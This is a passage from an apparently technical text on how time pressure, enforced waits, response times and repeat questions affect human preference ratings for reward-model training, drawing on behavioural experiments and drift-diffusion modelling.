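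Rewards may also change how people answer. In the Norwegian survey, 98% of answers about unemployment benefits matched the official records, and the figure hardly varied with the incentive. But no official record shows whether someone liked a chatbot's reply, and a user who earns a reward for each rating has a reason to click quickly. The extra raters' approval rate of 35% could therefore reflect either their opinions or careless clicking. The developer could test for carelessness by including a few pairs in which one reply is plainly wrong and checking whether rewarded users choose it more often.

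## Waiting periods and time pressure

A developer can also set a minimum time between when raters see the two replies and when they vote (a waiting period), or a maximum time (a deadline). Suppose the café raters are split at random into three equal groups. The first must vote within ten seconds, the second can vote whenever they like, and the third must wait a minute after seeing both replies. Because the split is random, the groups should want the same things on average, so if their votes differ by more than chance would produce, the timing caused the difference. With 1,000 raters in each group, the difference between two groups' vote shares has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

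Comparing votes cast under a deadline with votes cast after a wait shows only the net change. If a flattering reply gets 60% of the vote under the deadline and 40% after the wait, at least 20 in every 100 raters would answer differently under the two rules. The number could be higher, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. The experiments below involve chores, flour, films and money, not ratings of AI output.

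### Counting zeros now or later

In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016) asked 122 online workers to divide a dull job between two one-hour work periods. The job was to count the zeros in tables of zeros and ones, which took about a minute per table. Doing everything in the first period meant counting 40 tables. Leaving everything to the second meant counting 60, 50, 45 or 40, depending on the version of the choice. People could also split the work. They had to carry out one of their choices, drawn at random. The study lasted equally long whatever they chose, so nobody could leave early by working first. Postponing work gave them more free time in the first period but usually meant more work in total.

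| Group | Saw the options | Chose | First work period began | Average tables in first period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At the start | At the start | At the start | 30.4 |
| Waiting period | At the start | An hour later | An hour later | 35.4 |
| Commit | At the start | At the start | An hour later | 31.6 |
| Delay control | After an hour | After an hour | After an hour | 29.1 |

The waiting period increased the work people did first by 17% compared with choosing immediately (p = 0.02). The share of choices that put all the work in the first period rose from 46% to 73%.

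Imas and colleagues argue that the usual theories of impatience cannot explain this. With δ and β as in the earlier payment example, someone choosing just before the first work period tries to minimise

cost of work now + βδ × cost of work in the next period

where β is below 1 under present bias and equals 1 under the simpler theory, exponential discounting. People in the waiting group made their choice an hour later, but their work periods also came an hour later, so they faced exactly the same problem. Under both theories, the wait should make no difference.

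A present-biased person might still make up her mind at the start of the wait and stick to that plan. The plan would be more patient because both work periods are then in the future, so she discounts the second relative to the first by δ alone. The commit group tested this possibility, because its members made a binding choice at the start of the wait. They put only 1.25 more tables in the first period than the immediate group did, about a quarter of the effect of waiting. The difference between the commit and waiting groups was statistically significant (p = 0.04). In a model that included both present bias and the effect of waiting, Imas and colleagues estimated β at 0.91 and a separate factor of 0.84 for choosing without a wait. With only about 30 people in each group, the relative sizes of the two effects are uncertain.

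The delay control group also had an idle hour before choosing, but its members had not yet seen the options. They chose much as the immediate group did, so merely getting used to waiting does not explain the result. Imas and colleagues suggest that people use a wait to imagine the consequences. Forecasts of future costs and benefits are noisy, and a sensible person gives a noisy forecast less weight. In their model, the weight is

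1 / (1 + variance of the noise / variance of the real differences)

If the noise is as large as the real differences, the weight is 1/2. If further thought cuts the noise variance to a third, the weight rises to 3/4. A wait may similarly help the plain café reply, since its main point is about money running out in the fifth month and a rater may need time to picture that.

In a laboratory version with 72 people, who could not use their phones or talk to others, the effect was similar, at 14% (p = 0.012). Right after dividing up the work, participants answered puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. On the original three puzzles, people who had waited averaged 2.00 correct answers, compared with 1.97 for those who had not waited. Waiting seems to have made people think about the choice they had already seen without making them more careful in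 general. So a pause at the start of an annotation session, before annotators see any replies, would probably achieve little.

### Flour coupons in Bukavu

Imas and colleagues then tested a waiting period at a grocery store in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They gave 258 customers a coupon for flour, worth one bag on the first day it could be used and one more bag on each later day, up to five. Some customers could use the coupon immediately, while for others the schedule started a day later. Of the customers who didn't have to wait, 25% took a single bag on the first possible day, compared with 9% of those who did (p = 0.001).

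This evidence is weaker than the laboratory result. Customers without a wait were already in the shop, while the others had to come back whatever they decided. Customers who doubted that the shop would honour the coupon later also had a good reason to use it immediately. The effect remained after adjustments for distance from the shop and trust in other people, but Imas and colleagues acknowledge that these adjustments may not remove the problem.

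The wait made customers less likely to redeem on the first possible day. Among those who redeemed later, however, customers who had been made to wait did so 0.73 days sooner than the others. Imas and colleagues attribute this to selection, since customers who turned down flour they could have had immediately were probably more patient. Averaging over all customers avoids that selection problem, and the published figures imply that the waiting group collected no more flour on average than the other group.

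Imas and colleagues leave open how long a wait must be and whether it keeps working after many repetitions. Both questions matter for annotators, who judge many pairs of responses in a row and might wait thirty seconds for each rather than an hour or a day.

### Training an algorithm on rushed choices

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, trained algorithms on choices that people had made in a hurry or at leisure. This is the closest published parallel to training a reward model on rushed ratings. Participants picked four films they might watch from a list of 42. Each film came with a real review under an invented name, such as "Darnell P." or "Meredith H.", that suggested the reviewer's race and gender. The researchers assigned the names to films at random, so film quality could not explain any tendency to choose films recommended by people of the participant's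 own group.

The researchers gave a random half of the participants five minutes, told them this was not much time and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They gave the other half fifteen minutes, told them this was plenty and showed them a slower clock. They then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, using 70% of the participants in each condition. Both algorithms ranked films for the same remaining participants, so differences between the rankings came from the training data.

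| Favouritism toward one's own group | Rushed | Not rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (981 people), human choices | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Experiment 1, trained ranking | 2.7 slots | About 1 slot |
| Experiment 2 (753 white men), human choices | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Experiment 2, trained ranking | 3.3 slots | 1.9 slots |

In Experiment 1, people showed more favouritism when rushed, and so did the algorithm that learned from them. Favouritism in human choices is measured as a difference in the chance of picking a film, in percentage points. The paper gives inconsistent figures for people who were not rushed, 1.4 points in the text and 0.9 (not statistically significant) in the regression results. The regression still shows that rushing increased favouritism, by 2.1 points with a standard error of 1.0.

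Experiment 2 is harder to interpret. People showed no significant favouritism in either condition, and the estimate was slightly lower when they were rushed. Yet both algorithms favoured films from the participants' own group, and the one trained on rushed choices did so more. Agan and colleagues offer two reasons why a bias can be easier to see in an algorithm than in the people it learned from. First, a single choice depends on things the algorithm has no data on, such as mood, while the algorithm's prediction averages over similar cases, so a small but steady gap is easier to see. Second, ranking can magnify the gap. If the predicted chances of neighbouring films differ by 0.1 points, a name that adds half a point moves a film up five places.

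The same averaging can make a chance pattern look like a real one. Even if names influenced nobody, the training choices would contain a chance gap between the groups. The algorithm would learn that gap and apply it to every film, so a significance test on its predictions would detect a consistent difference. The paper's tests appear to treat each trained algorithm as fixed, which ignores this source of error. Experiment 2 shows that training can turn an undetectable gap into a visible one, but it is weak evidence that rushing caused the gap. A developer running such a test on a reward model could retrain the model on many random samples of raters and measure how much the gap varies.

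It is also unclear why the name mattered more in a hurry. Agan and colleagues think it influenced people without their intending it to. They argue that if people had used the name to predict whether they would like the film, it would have mattered in unhurried choices too. But people with no time to read the reviews have good reason to rely more on clues they can take in at a glance. A rushed rater might similarly judge a reply by its length or headings. The clock also made some participants anxious, so the rushed condition added stress as well as reducing time.

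A third experiment showed how such a bias can reinforce itself. Agan and colleagues gave 757 white men the rushed task, with the films either in random order or ranked by the algorithm trained on Experiment 2's rushed choices. Favouritism in the men's choices was about 1 percentage point with the random order and about 4 with the ranking, because the films at the top of the ranking came disproportionately from their own group. A chatbot trained on hurried votes would likewise change which replies later raters compare.

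To see whether a similar pattern exists outside the laboratory, the team audited two Facebook algorithms. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each News Feed post from a person. Among posts that users rated equally, the algorithm placed those from people of the user's own race 1.19 slots higher. The audit detected no favouritism in "People You May Know", which suggests new friends. An audit of about 200 Hindu and Muslim users in India found that posts from people of the user's own religion had an advantage of 1.11 slots in News Feed, and again detected no favouritism in the friend suggestions. In a separate survey, people said they thought more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post.

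These results fit the theory but isolate the effect of haste less well than the film experiments do. Nobody randomly assigned users to quick or careful decisions, and the two algorithms differ in what they rank and probably in many other ways that outsiders cannot see. Users also rated posts and suggested friends on different measures, namely how much they wanted to see the post and how familiar they were with the person.

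Agan (2025) and three co-investigators registered two new, larger tests of the film experiment, also under the title *Automating Automaticity*, with 1,600 white men in each. The rushed group has a five-minute limit in one experiment and a one-minute limit in the other, because the researchers do not know how fast people must go before they choose automatically. They planned to run both in July 2025, but the registry listed no results, data or papers as of March 2026. In April 2026, an economics database still listed Agan and colleagues' original study only as a working paper.

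### People who miss the deadline

A deadline can make the choices of fast and slow groups differ for reasons unrelated to haste, as a dispute about generosity shows. In 2012 Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people gave more to a common pot when they had to decide quickly. Each member of a group of four gets $4 and decides how much to contribute. The experimenters double the contributions and divide them equally, so the group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each person gets back only half of what she puts in. Some players had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least ten seconds.

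In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated one of these experiments in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. The table shows how much more the people under time pressure gave, in percentage points of the maximum contribution.

| | Everyone included | Only people who kept to the time rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Replication | −0.4 | 10.4 |

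In the replication, 65.9% of the people under time pressure missed the deadline, while 7.5% of those told to wait answered too soon. Excluding everyone who broke the timing rules therefore removed most of the slow deciders from the first group and almost none from the second. Earlier studies had found that slow deciders give less, so the people left in the time-pressure group were likely to be more generous to begin with. Bouwmeester and colleagues concluded that the results were consistent with this kind of selection and with time pressure having no effect.

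The same thing could happen on the café screen. Suppose half the raters read quickly and 70% of them choose flattery, while the other half read slowly and 50% of them choose it. Suppose also that timing changes nobody's vote. If the slow readers all miss a ten-second deadline and the developer drops them, 70% of the remaining rushed raters choose flattery. In the group that has to wait, everyone complies and 60% choose it. The developer would wrongly attribute the ten-point difference to haste. The quick raters aren't necessarily impulsive either, since people with a strong preference may need less time to decide.

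Including everyone avoids this bias because it keeps the groups as they were randomly assigned. But an average over everyone can hide a real effect if few people hurry. In the replication, 34.1% of the time-pressure group answered within ten seconds, compared with 7.5% of the delay group, a difference of 26.6 percentage points. By the reasoning used for the job-training lottery, dividing the −0.37-point difference in contributions by 0.266 gives an estimated effect of −1.4 points for people whom the instructions moved across the ten-second line. This assumes the instructions affected contributions only by moving people across that line, but someone who took twelve seconds under time pressure may well have felt rushed too.

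It is better to get people to meet the deadline in the first place. In *Is intuition really cooperative?*, Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018) let 935 participants practise with the response slider and told them that they could earn nothing from the task if they broke the time rule. Compliance was high in both conditions, and people under time pressure gave more. There is therefore evidence on both sides, although Isler and colleagues note that none of the 12 earlier experiments by groups unconnected with the original team had found a positive effect. A 2019 study, *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis*, again found no significant difference (p = 0.65).

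Isler and colleagues also addressed the concern that hurried people might give more because they misunderstood the game. In the replication, 35.9% of participants could not correctly say which contribution was best for themselves and which was best for the group. But those questions had no time limit, so hurried players could have worked out the rules after choosing. Isler and colleagues therefore put random time limits on the comprehension questions too, and concluded that misunderstanding did not explain their result. A developer could similarly ask raters, under the same time limit, what the user in the prompt wanted to know.

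The rating screen also needs a rule for late answers. If it submits whichever reply is ticked when time runs out, it will record slow readers as choosing the default. A developer who is also testing defaults would then mistake slow reading for a tendency to accept the preselected reply. Recording late answers and keeping them in the analysis avoids both this error and the bias from excluding people who answer late.

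### Waits that people fill, and replies they forget

People do not necessarily use an imposed wait to think. During the waiting hour in the online study by Imas and colleagues, people cooked, watched television or read. Participants in the laboratory could also watch videos, yet the wait still affected their choices. However, they knew a bad choice could leave them counting zeros for up to 20 minutes. An annotator has less at stake, and if she is paid per pair, she may use a thirty-second wait to start on another job. In the experiment with slow chatbot replies described earlier, hardly anyone reported using the pause to plan their next question.

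A developer could record whether the page with the replies stayed open and visible during the wait. But excluding raters who left the page would repeat the mistake of excluding those who missed a deadline, because people who stay may like different replies from people who leave. The developer can still use the record to check how much thinking time the wait could have given raters.

Long waits also test memory. A rater has to remember two pieces of prose, not just a few numbers like the workers in the counting experiment. If she votes the next day without seeing the replies again, she may remember the praise for her courage and forget the calculation about the rent. Her delayed vote could then be less considered than her first reaction. If she does see the replies again, a change in her vote might come from the second reading and not from the wait. To tell these apart, the developer needs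 another group that reads both replies twice in a row and then votes without waiting.

Some raters won't come back after the wait. Only one of the 258 customers in Bukavu failed to use the coupon, but they had free flour to collect. If impatient raters drop out, the next day's votes will look more thoughtful even if nobody has changed their mind.

### When time pressure moves everyone the same way

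Suppose that the developer avoids all these problems and finds a 60% vote for flattery among rushed raters and 40% among unhurried ones. Treating time pressure as a frame, she could apply the formula for frame-consistent raters. That requires frame monotonicity, which here means

Y_i(rushed) ≥ Y_i(unhurried) for every rater

If haste pushes some raters toward flattery and none away from it, 40% of raters would choose the flattering reply at either speed, 40% would choose the plain one at either speed, and 20% would switch from the flattering reply to the plain one when they had more time. Without that assumption, the share who would switch in either direction could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. At 100%, the 60 in every 100 raters who chose flattery when rushed would all switch to the plain reply, and the 40 who chose the plain reply would all switch to flattery.

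The theory behind the generosity experiments makes a similar assumption, which Bouwmeester and colleagues explain as the view that people's intuitions vary but deliberation always favours selfishness. The evidence gives some reason to doubt this, since even the average effect of time pressure depends on how the experiment is set up. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, found that time pressure increased giving when the instructions described the game as a competition, but not when they used the standard cooperative wording. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports that extreme time pressure reduced cooperation in a related game, in an experiment where the clock ran while people read the instructions so that they could not work out a decision beforehand.

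How tight the deadline is could matter just as much to raters. In an invented case, raters given three seconds may have read almost nothing and split evenly. After ten seconds, they may have reached the compliment, and 60% choose flattery. After a minute, they have read about the rent, and the share choosing flattery falls to 40%. Extra time first helps flattery and then hurts it. Monotonicity could hold between ten seconds and a minute, but not in the same direction across all three limits.

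The assumption is most plausible when the two replies differ in one named feature. If both give the same advice and only one opens with a compliment, haste would probably favour the compliment, and few raters would be put off by it at first and come round to it later. The assumption is also reasonable for length, though less clearly so. A long reply can look thorough at a glance, but some hurried raters may choose the short one because they can finish reading it. As with defaults, the developer can look for groups of raters in whom haste has the opposite effect.

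Monotonicity, the assumption that haste shifts raters' choices in only one direction, is implausible for arbitrary pairs of replies. One reply may be warm and vague, while the other is long, neatly formatted and wrong about the figures. Haste could draw one rater to the warmth and another to the formatting. If 15 of every 100 raters switch in each direction, the vote share stays the same, so the developer sees no effect even though 30 raters changed their answers. Asking the same people again after a delay would reveal individual changes, but their first answers could influence their second ones.

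A developer could use the design of the film experiment to study one feature across many different pairs of replies. Agan and colleagues attached names to films at random, which let them measure the effect of a name without having to find films that were otherwise identical. The developer could add an opening compliment to one randomly chosen reply in each pair, randomise the time limit, and count how often raters pick the reply with the compliment. Other differences between the replies would balance out on average, and monotonicity would have to hold only for the effect of haste on the appeal of a compliment.

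## What response times can and cannot show

A developer who doesn't want to impose time limits could record how long raters take, which would require little extra work. Fast votes aren't necessarily more impulsive than slow ones, though, because raters who set their own pace also take longer when a choice is harder. Most of the evidence on response times comes from choices about money and from simulations, though one team has tried using them with real ratings of chatbot replies.

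### How evidence adds up to a choice

Psychologists often explain choices and their timing with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running tally of noisy evidence. For a rater comparing the two café replies, it works like this:

1. She takes in the replies. The time this needs is called non-decision time, because she has not yet begun to weigh them.
2. She starts a tally at zero. Evidence for the flattering reply pushes it up, and evidence for the plain reply pushes it down.
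3. The tally moves at an average rate v, called the drift, which is the difference in value between the two replies for her. Random noise pushes it off course along the way.
4. She picks the flattering reply if the tally reaches +a and the plain reply if it reaches −a. A more cautious rater has a higher threshold a.

If the noise has a variance of one per unit of time, the model gives

chance of picking the flattering reply = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

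average decision time = (a/v) tanh(av), or a² if v = 0

The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large. The first line is the Bradley-Terry formula with 2av as the difference in reward, so the model adds a prediction about time to a formula developers already use.

| Threshold a | Drift v | Picks the flattering reply | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
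| 1 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 55% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 0.19 |

With a threshold of 1, a rater who slightly prefers the flattering reply takes about twice as long to choose as one who strongly prefers it. Both weigh the evidence in the same way and with the same caution, so the first rater is slower because her choice is closer. Her answer is also less reliable, since she picks the reply she likes less 40% of the time.

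Halving the threshold mimics time pressure, because a hurried rater has to decide on less evidence. Her votes then move toward an even split, so an option she would choose 60% of the time drops to 55%, and one she would choose 98% of the time drops to 88%. Rushed votes can therefore differ from unhurried ones even if raters have no separate impulsive system.

### Why a fast answer need not be an intuitive one

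A fast answer isn't necessarily intuitive, even if intuition is fast. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two experimenters who want to know whether people intuitively favour ale or bourbon. One happens to offer excellent ales and poor bourbons, so most people choose ale easily and quickly, and the experimenter concludes that they intuitively favour ale. The other offers poor ales and excellent bourbons, finds that bourbon choices are faster, and reaches the opposite conclusion about the same people.

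The same thing can happen with the café replies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of raters strongly prefer the flattering reply (v = 3), the rest have a weaker preference for the plain one (v = −1), and all of them have a threshold of 1. The flattering reply gets 47% of the votes. Those votes take 0.40 time units on average, while votes for the plain reply take 0.76. The flattering reply looks like the impulsive choice, even though all the raters decided in the same way.

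Krajbich and colleagues found this pattern in real choices. In one experiment, 25 people repeatedly chose between a division of money that was better for themselves and one that was better for someone else. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1 seconds, a statistically significant difference. But people chose selfishly 64% of the time, so the selfish option was more often the easy one. Once the researchers accounted for how much each person valued the two options, the difference in speed disappeared.

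The researchers could also create a difference in response times by selecting questions. In another dataset, 41 people chose between $25 now and a larger payment later. They chose the immediate money 53% of the time, and both choices took about equally long. When the researchers kept only the questions where the immediate payment was relatively attractive, choosing it looked significantly faster.

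In their third experiment, 175 participants each played the common-pot game from the generosity dispute at three rates of return. If people are intuitively generous, the faster half should give more at every rate.

| Return to each group member per point contributed | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

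People who decided faster gave less when contributing was expensive and more when it was cheap. The difference in the middle row could be due to chance. A developer could similarly make either flattery or plain speaking look impulsive by changing which pairs of replies raters see.

Slow answers are not reliably thoughtful either. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) timed 391 people on the trick puzzles of the Cognitive Reflection Test and found that response time was only weakly related to accuracy.

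Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking fast and slow*, agree that speed alone doesn't show whether an answer is intuitive, but they defend a narrower use of response times. Suppose people read that Paul seems like a doctor but comes from a group made up almost entirely of nurses. In one experiment they describe, most people followed the stereotype in problems like this, but took about five seconds longer to do so than when the numbers and the stereotype agreed. The delay suggests they noticed the conflict.

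A developer could borrow this design by showing some raters a flattering reply with the wrong figure for the rent and others the same reply with the right figure. If raters who see the error take longer but still choose the flattering reply, some of them probably noticed the error. The drift-diffusion model can also explain the delay, as Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge, because the error makes the two replies closer in appeal. Response times are still more informative here because only the figure differs and raters are assigned to each version at random.

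### When haste reverses a preference

The critique by Krajbich and colleagues concerns the time people happen to take. They say it doesn't directly address experiments that impose time pressure. In those experiments, researchers can use the model to test whether time pressure does more than lower a rater's threshold. A rater whose drift favours the plain reply will choose it more than half the time at any threshold. So if she mostly chooses flattery when rushed and the plain reply when unhurried, something besides a lower threshold must have changed her votes.

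One possibility is that her tally doesn't start at zero. She may expect to like the warmer reply and need less evidence to choose it. If the tally starts at s, the chance that she picks the flattering reply is

(1 − e^(−2v(a + s))) / (1 − e^(−4av))

The table uses a drift of 0.4 toward the plain reply (v = −0.4).

| Threshold a | Picks flattery, no head start (s = 0) | Picks flattery, small head start (s = 0.2) |
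|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 20% |
| 1 | 31% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 61% |

The head start hardly matters when the rater is cautious, but it decides most of her votes when she is rushed.

*Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* (Chen and Krajbich, 2018) found signs of such a head start. The researchers asked 102 people to make 200 choices about dividing money, some within two seconds, some after a ten-second wait and some with no time rule. Under time pressure, generous people became more generous and selfish people became more selfish. Without a head start, time pressure should have pushed everyone toward an even split. The researchers also used the choices made without a time rule to estimate each person's starting point. It tended to be closer to the selfish option for people who became more selfish under pressure, and closer to the generous option for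 those who became more generous.

A head start could come from impulse or from experience. Chen and Krajbich compare it to a prior belief and do not specify its source. An annotator who has judged thousands of replies may have learned that the plainer of two replies is usually better, and her head start would then improve her quick votes.

Attention is another possible explanation. Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, tracked the eye movements of people who had either 1.5 or 10 seconds to accept or reject a division of money. Those with 1.5 seconds tended to look first at their own payment. Where people looked early on helped predict how time pressure changed their generosity, while estimated head starts did not. When the researchers made people look at the other person's payment instead, generosity rose, but only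 under time pressure. Rushed raters may similarly favour flattery because the compliment comes first. A developer could test this by moving the compliment to the end of the reply for a random half of raters.

The test works for one person who makes many choices but can fail for a crowd. In the earlier example, 40 raters strongly prefer flattery and 60 less strongly prefer the plain reply. When their threshold falls from 1 to 0.5, the vote for flattery rises from 47% to 54%, although no rater has a head start toward either reply. Haste causes more errors among the 60 because their preference is weaker. So even a reversed majority doesn't prove that raters have an impulse toward flattery. The developer needs several choices from each rater under both time rules.

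### Learning how strongly people prefer a reply

Response times may still help measure how strongly a rater prefers one reply over another, which a vote does not show. People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger, so Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, studied whether response times could reveal that strength. Several teams have since applied the idea to machine learning.

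The drift-diffusion model gives a simple way to do it. Code a vote for the flattering reply as +1 and a vote for the plain one as −1. The average vote is then tanh(av), and dividing it by the average decision time gives

average vote / average time = v / a

Response times help most when almost everyone agrees. With a threshold of 1, drifts of 2 and 3 produce vote shares of 98.2% and 99.8%, which are hard to tell apart without hundreds of votes. The average times, 0.48 and 0.33, differ much more clearly. Response times add little for close calls. Drifts of 0.2 and 0.4 produce average times of 0.99 and 0.95, while the vote shares are 60% and 69%.

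Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used this ratio in an algorithm that asks a person a series of questions to find their favourite option within a fixed time. They assumed that a person's preferences are a weighted sum of each option's features and that the non-decision time is known. They fitted the model to participants in three datasets of human choices, then simulated how those people would answer the algorithm's questions. Using times as well as choices reduced errors for all three datasets. Ignoring the non-decision time made little difference.

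Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the approach to neural-network reward models. They needed to deal with the fact that each pair of outputs usually gets only one answer, so the average time for that pair has to come from an estimate, which may be wrong. Their training method chooses the reward difference r that minimises the average of

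[Y − (T − t)r̃ − rt]²

Here Y is the vote, T is the time the rater took, t is the estimated average time, and r̃ is a rough first estimate of r. If t is too high, the errors in the second and third terms nearly cancel, so a moderate error in t has little effect. The main analysis assumes that all raters share one reward function and that the threshold and non-decision time are known.

The team tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of AI-generated images, where it recovered rewards more accurately than training on votes alone. However, they used an existing scoring model's output as the true reward and simulated both the votes and the response times with the drift-diffusion model. The test therefore shows that the statistical method works if raters behave as that model predicts, but not whether real raters behave that way.

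*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that faster answers go with stronger preferences within a suitable group of comparisons, such as those by one annotator. The method ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster ones, so an annotator who is slow at everything causes no problem. On simulated data, it matched ordinary training with 61–83% as many comparisons.

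The team then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot replies, with four judgments for each pair. Response time was not a useful measure of preference strength there. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this may be because the annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their answers, which added to the recorded time. Measuring strength by agreement among the four annotators worked better, raising the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. Using the annotators' own statements that a preference was clear or slight raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

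Response times for chatbot ratings also include reading time. If a rater spends forty seconds reading two replies and three seconds choosing, a slightly longer reply can change the total more than her strength of preference does. Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks, non-decision time, which includes reading, may depend on the text. A developer could start the clock when the rater reaches the end of the second reply, but many raters will have started deciding before then.

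*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) allows for raters with different preferences. In the café example, votes favour the plain reply, 53% to 47%, but the average drift is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 toward flattery, because the minority's preference is stronger. This average can't be determined from votes alone. The team proved that adding response times makes it possible, even if each anonymous rater answers only once, provided that raters follow the drift-diffusion model and share the same threshold.

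Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between money today and $10 later. They estimated each person's preferences from that person's choices and used the average as the target. They then hid who had made each choice and tried to recover the target from up to 5,000 choices. Their method's estimate had a similarity of 0.998 to the target, where 1 means that the two weigh money against delay in the same proportion. The votes-only method levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement is small, and the data again concern money. The researchers say that standard datasets for training language models do not yet record response times.

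The assumption of a shared threshold matters because a careless rater also answers quickly. A rater with a drift of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5 takes 0.25 time units on average. Under a method that assumes everyone has a threshold of 1, such a short time would indicate a strong preference. But if she is paid per pair, she may just be hurrying to finish.

### A strong preference can still be impulsive

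These methods estimate how strongly a rater prefers one reply, but not whether she would still prefer it after thinking. One rater might read only the opening compliment and love it, while another checks the sums about the rent and clearly prefers the plain reply. If their drifts are 2 and −2 and their thresholds are equal, the model predicts the same average decision time for both. They differ in what they considered, which the drift doesn't measure.

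Weighting votes by strength can make the problem worse. If the 40 raters who strongly prefer flattery are reacting to the compliment, averaging preference strength turns a narrow defeat for flattery into a win. The average would correctly estimate how raters felt when they voted, but using it would train the chatbot on their impulse.

The strength of a preference is more closely related to whether people repeat it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart. They favoured the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons, and were less consistent when they had first called a reply only "slightly better". The paper therefore tested models only on the "much better" judgments. This is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but people can also prefer the same reply both times because it flatters them.

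*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes answer without having a stable view, and that the field has no good way to tell when this happens. The drift-diffusion model would represent indifference as zero drift and predict a slow answer, but a real annotator with no view may just click quickly.

Response times are more useful for ruling out reflection than for confirming it. If a rater votes two seconds after two 400-word replies appear, she can't have read them. But answering faster than other raters doesn't prove that she acted on impulse. The review *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* notes that even the faster answers in an experiment may have taken long enough for deliberate thought. A rater who takes five minutes may have spent the time comparing the replies, or may have left her desk.

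## Asking again later

A developer could ask a rater again to see whether she stands by her answer, which the speed of her vote doesn't show. Most of the experiments on defaults, effort and waiting questioned each person once, so they show only the net difference between groups. Asking each rater twice shows whether she changed her answer. The developer can repeat the question, point out two answers that contradict each other and let the rater revise them, or ask again once she knows how things turned out. Researchers have tried repeating the question and asking in hindsight for ratings of AI output, but the revision experiments below concern lotteries and investments.

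### The same question twice

The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own earlier choice 68% of the time, a figure with at least two very different explanations. Suppose a rater picks her favourite reply with probability p each time, regardless of her earlier answer. She then gives the same answer twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.8 this comes to 68%, so everyone could have a real preference and pick the other reply by accident one time in five. The result would also be 68% if 36% of judgments never changed and the other 64% were coin tosses, half of which matched by luck (0.36 + 0.32). A third answer would not help separate these explanations, since all three answers would be identical 52% of the time under either one. A fourth would begin to separate them, because the answers would split two against two in 15% of cases under the first explanation and 24%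 under the second.

Random variation in raters' choices can also look like reflection. Suppose half the café raters prefer each reply, and each rater picks their favourite 80% of the time. If the developer goes back only to those who chose flattery, 32% of them will choose the plain reply the second time, although nobody has reconsidered. Asking everyone again reveals the problem, because as many raters switch to flattery as away from it.

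Asking again also helps to distinguish an inconsistent rater from one who consistently disagrees with others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI replies were. They agreed only modestly with each other about similarity of meaning, at 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But each annotator's ratings were highly stable when they saw the same pair again after a substantial delay, with the replies in reverse order. However, people may find it easier to be consistent about similarity than about which reply is better.

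### Conflicting ratings in two datasets

Public datasets rarely include planned repeats, so *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searched two for accidental ones. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries chatted with 21 language models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The website recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 requests a user might make to a chatbot, rather than the chatbot's replies, from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

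Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to measure how close prompts were in meaning. They paired two prompts if the same person had rated both and their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 candidate pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

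Neither percentage cleanly measures how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had the same reply as well as the same prompt, and different replies may deserve different scores. The PRISM figure also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers count. In the paper's appendix, they applied the same similarity threshold to a wider pool of 43,933 pairs and found 55% of them inconsistent.

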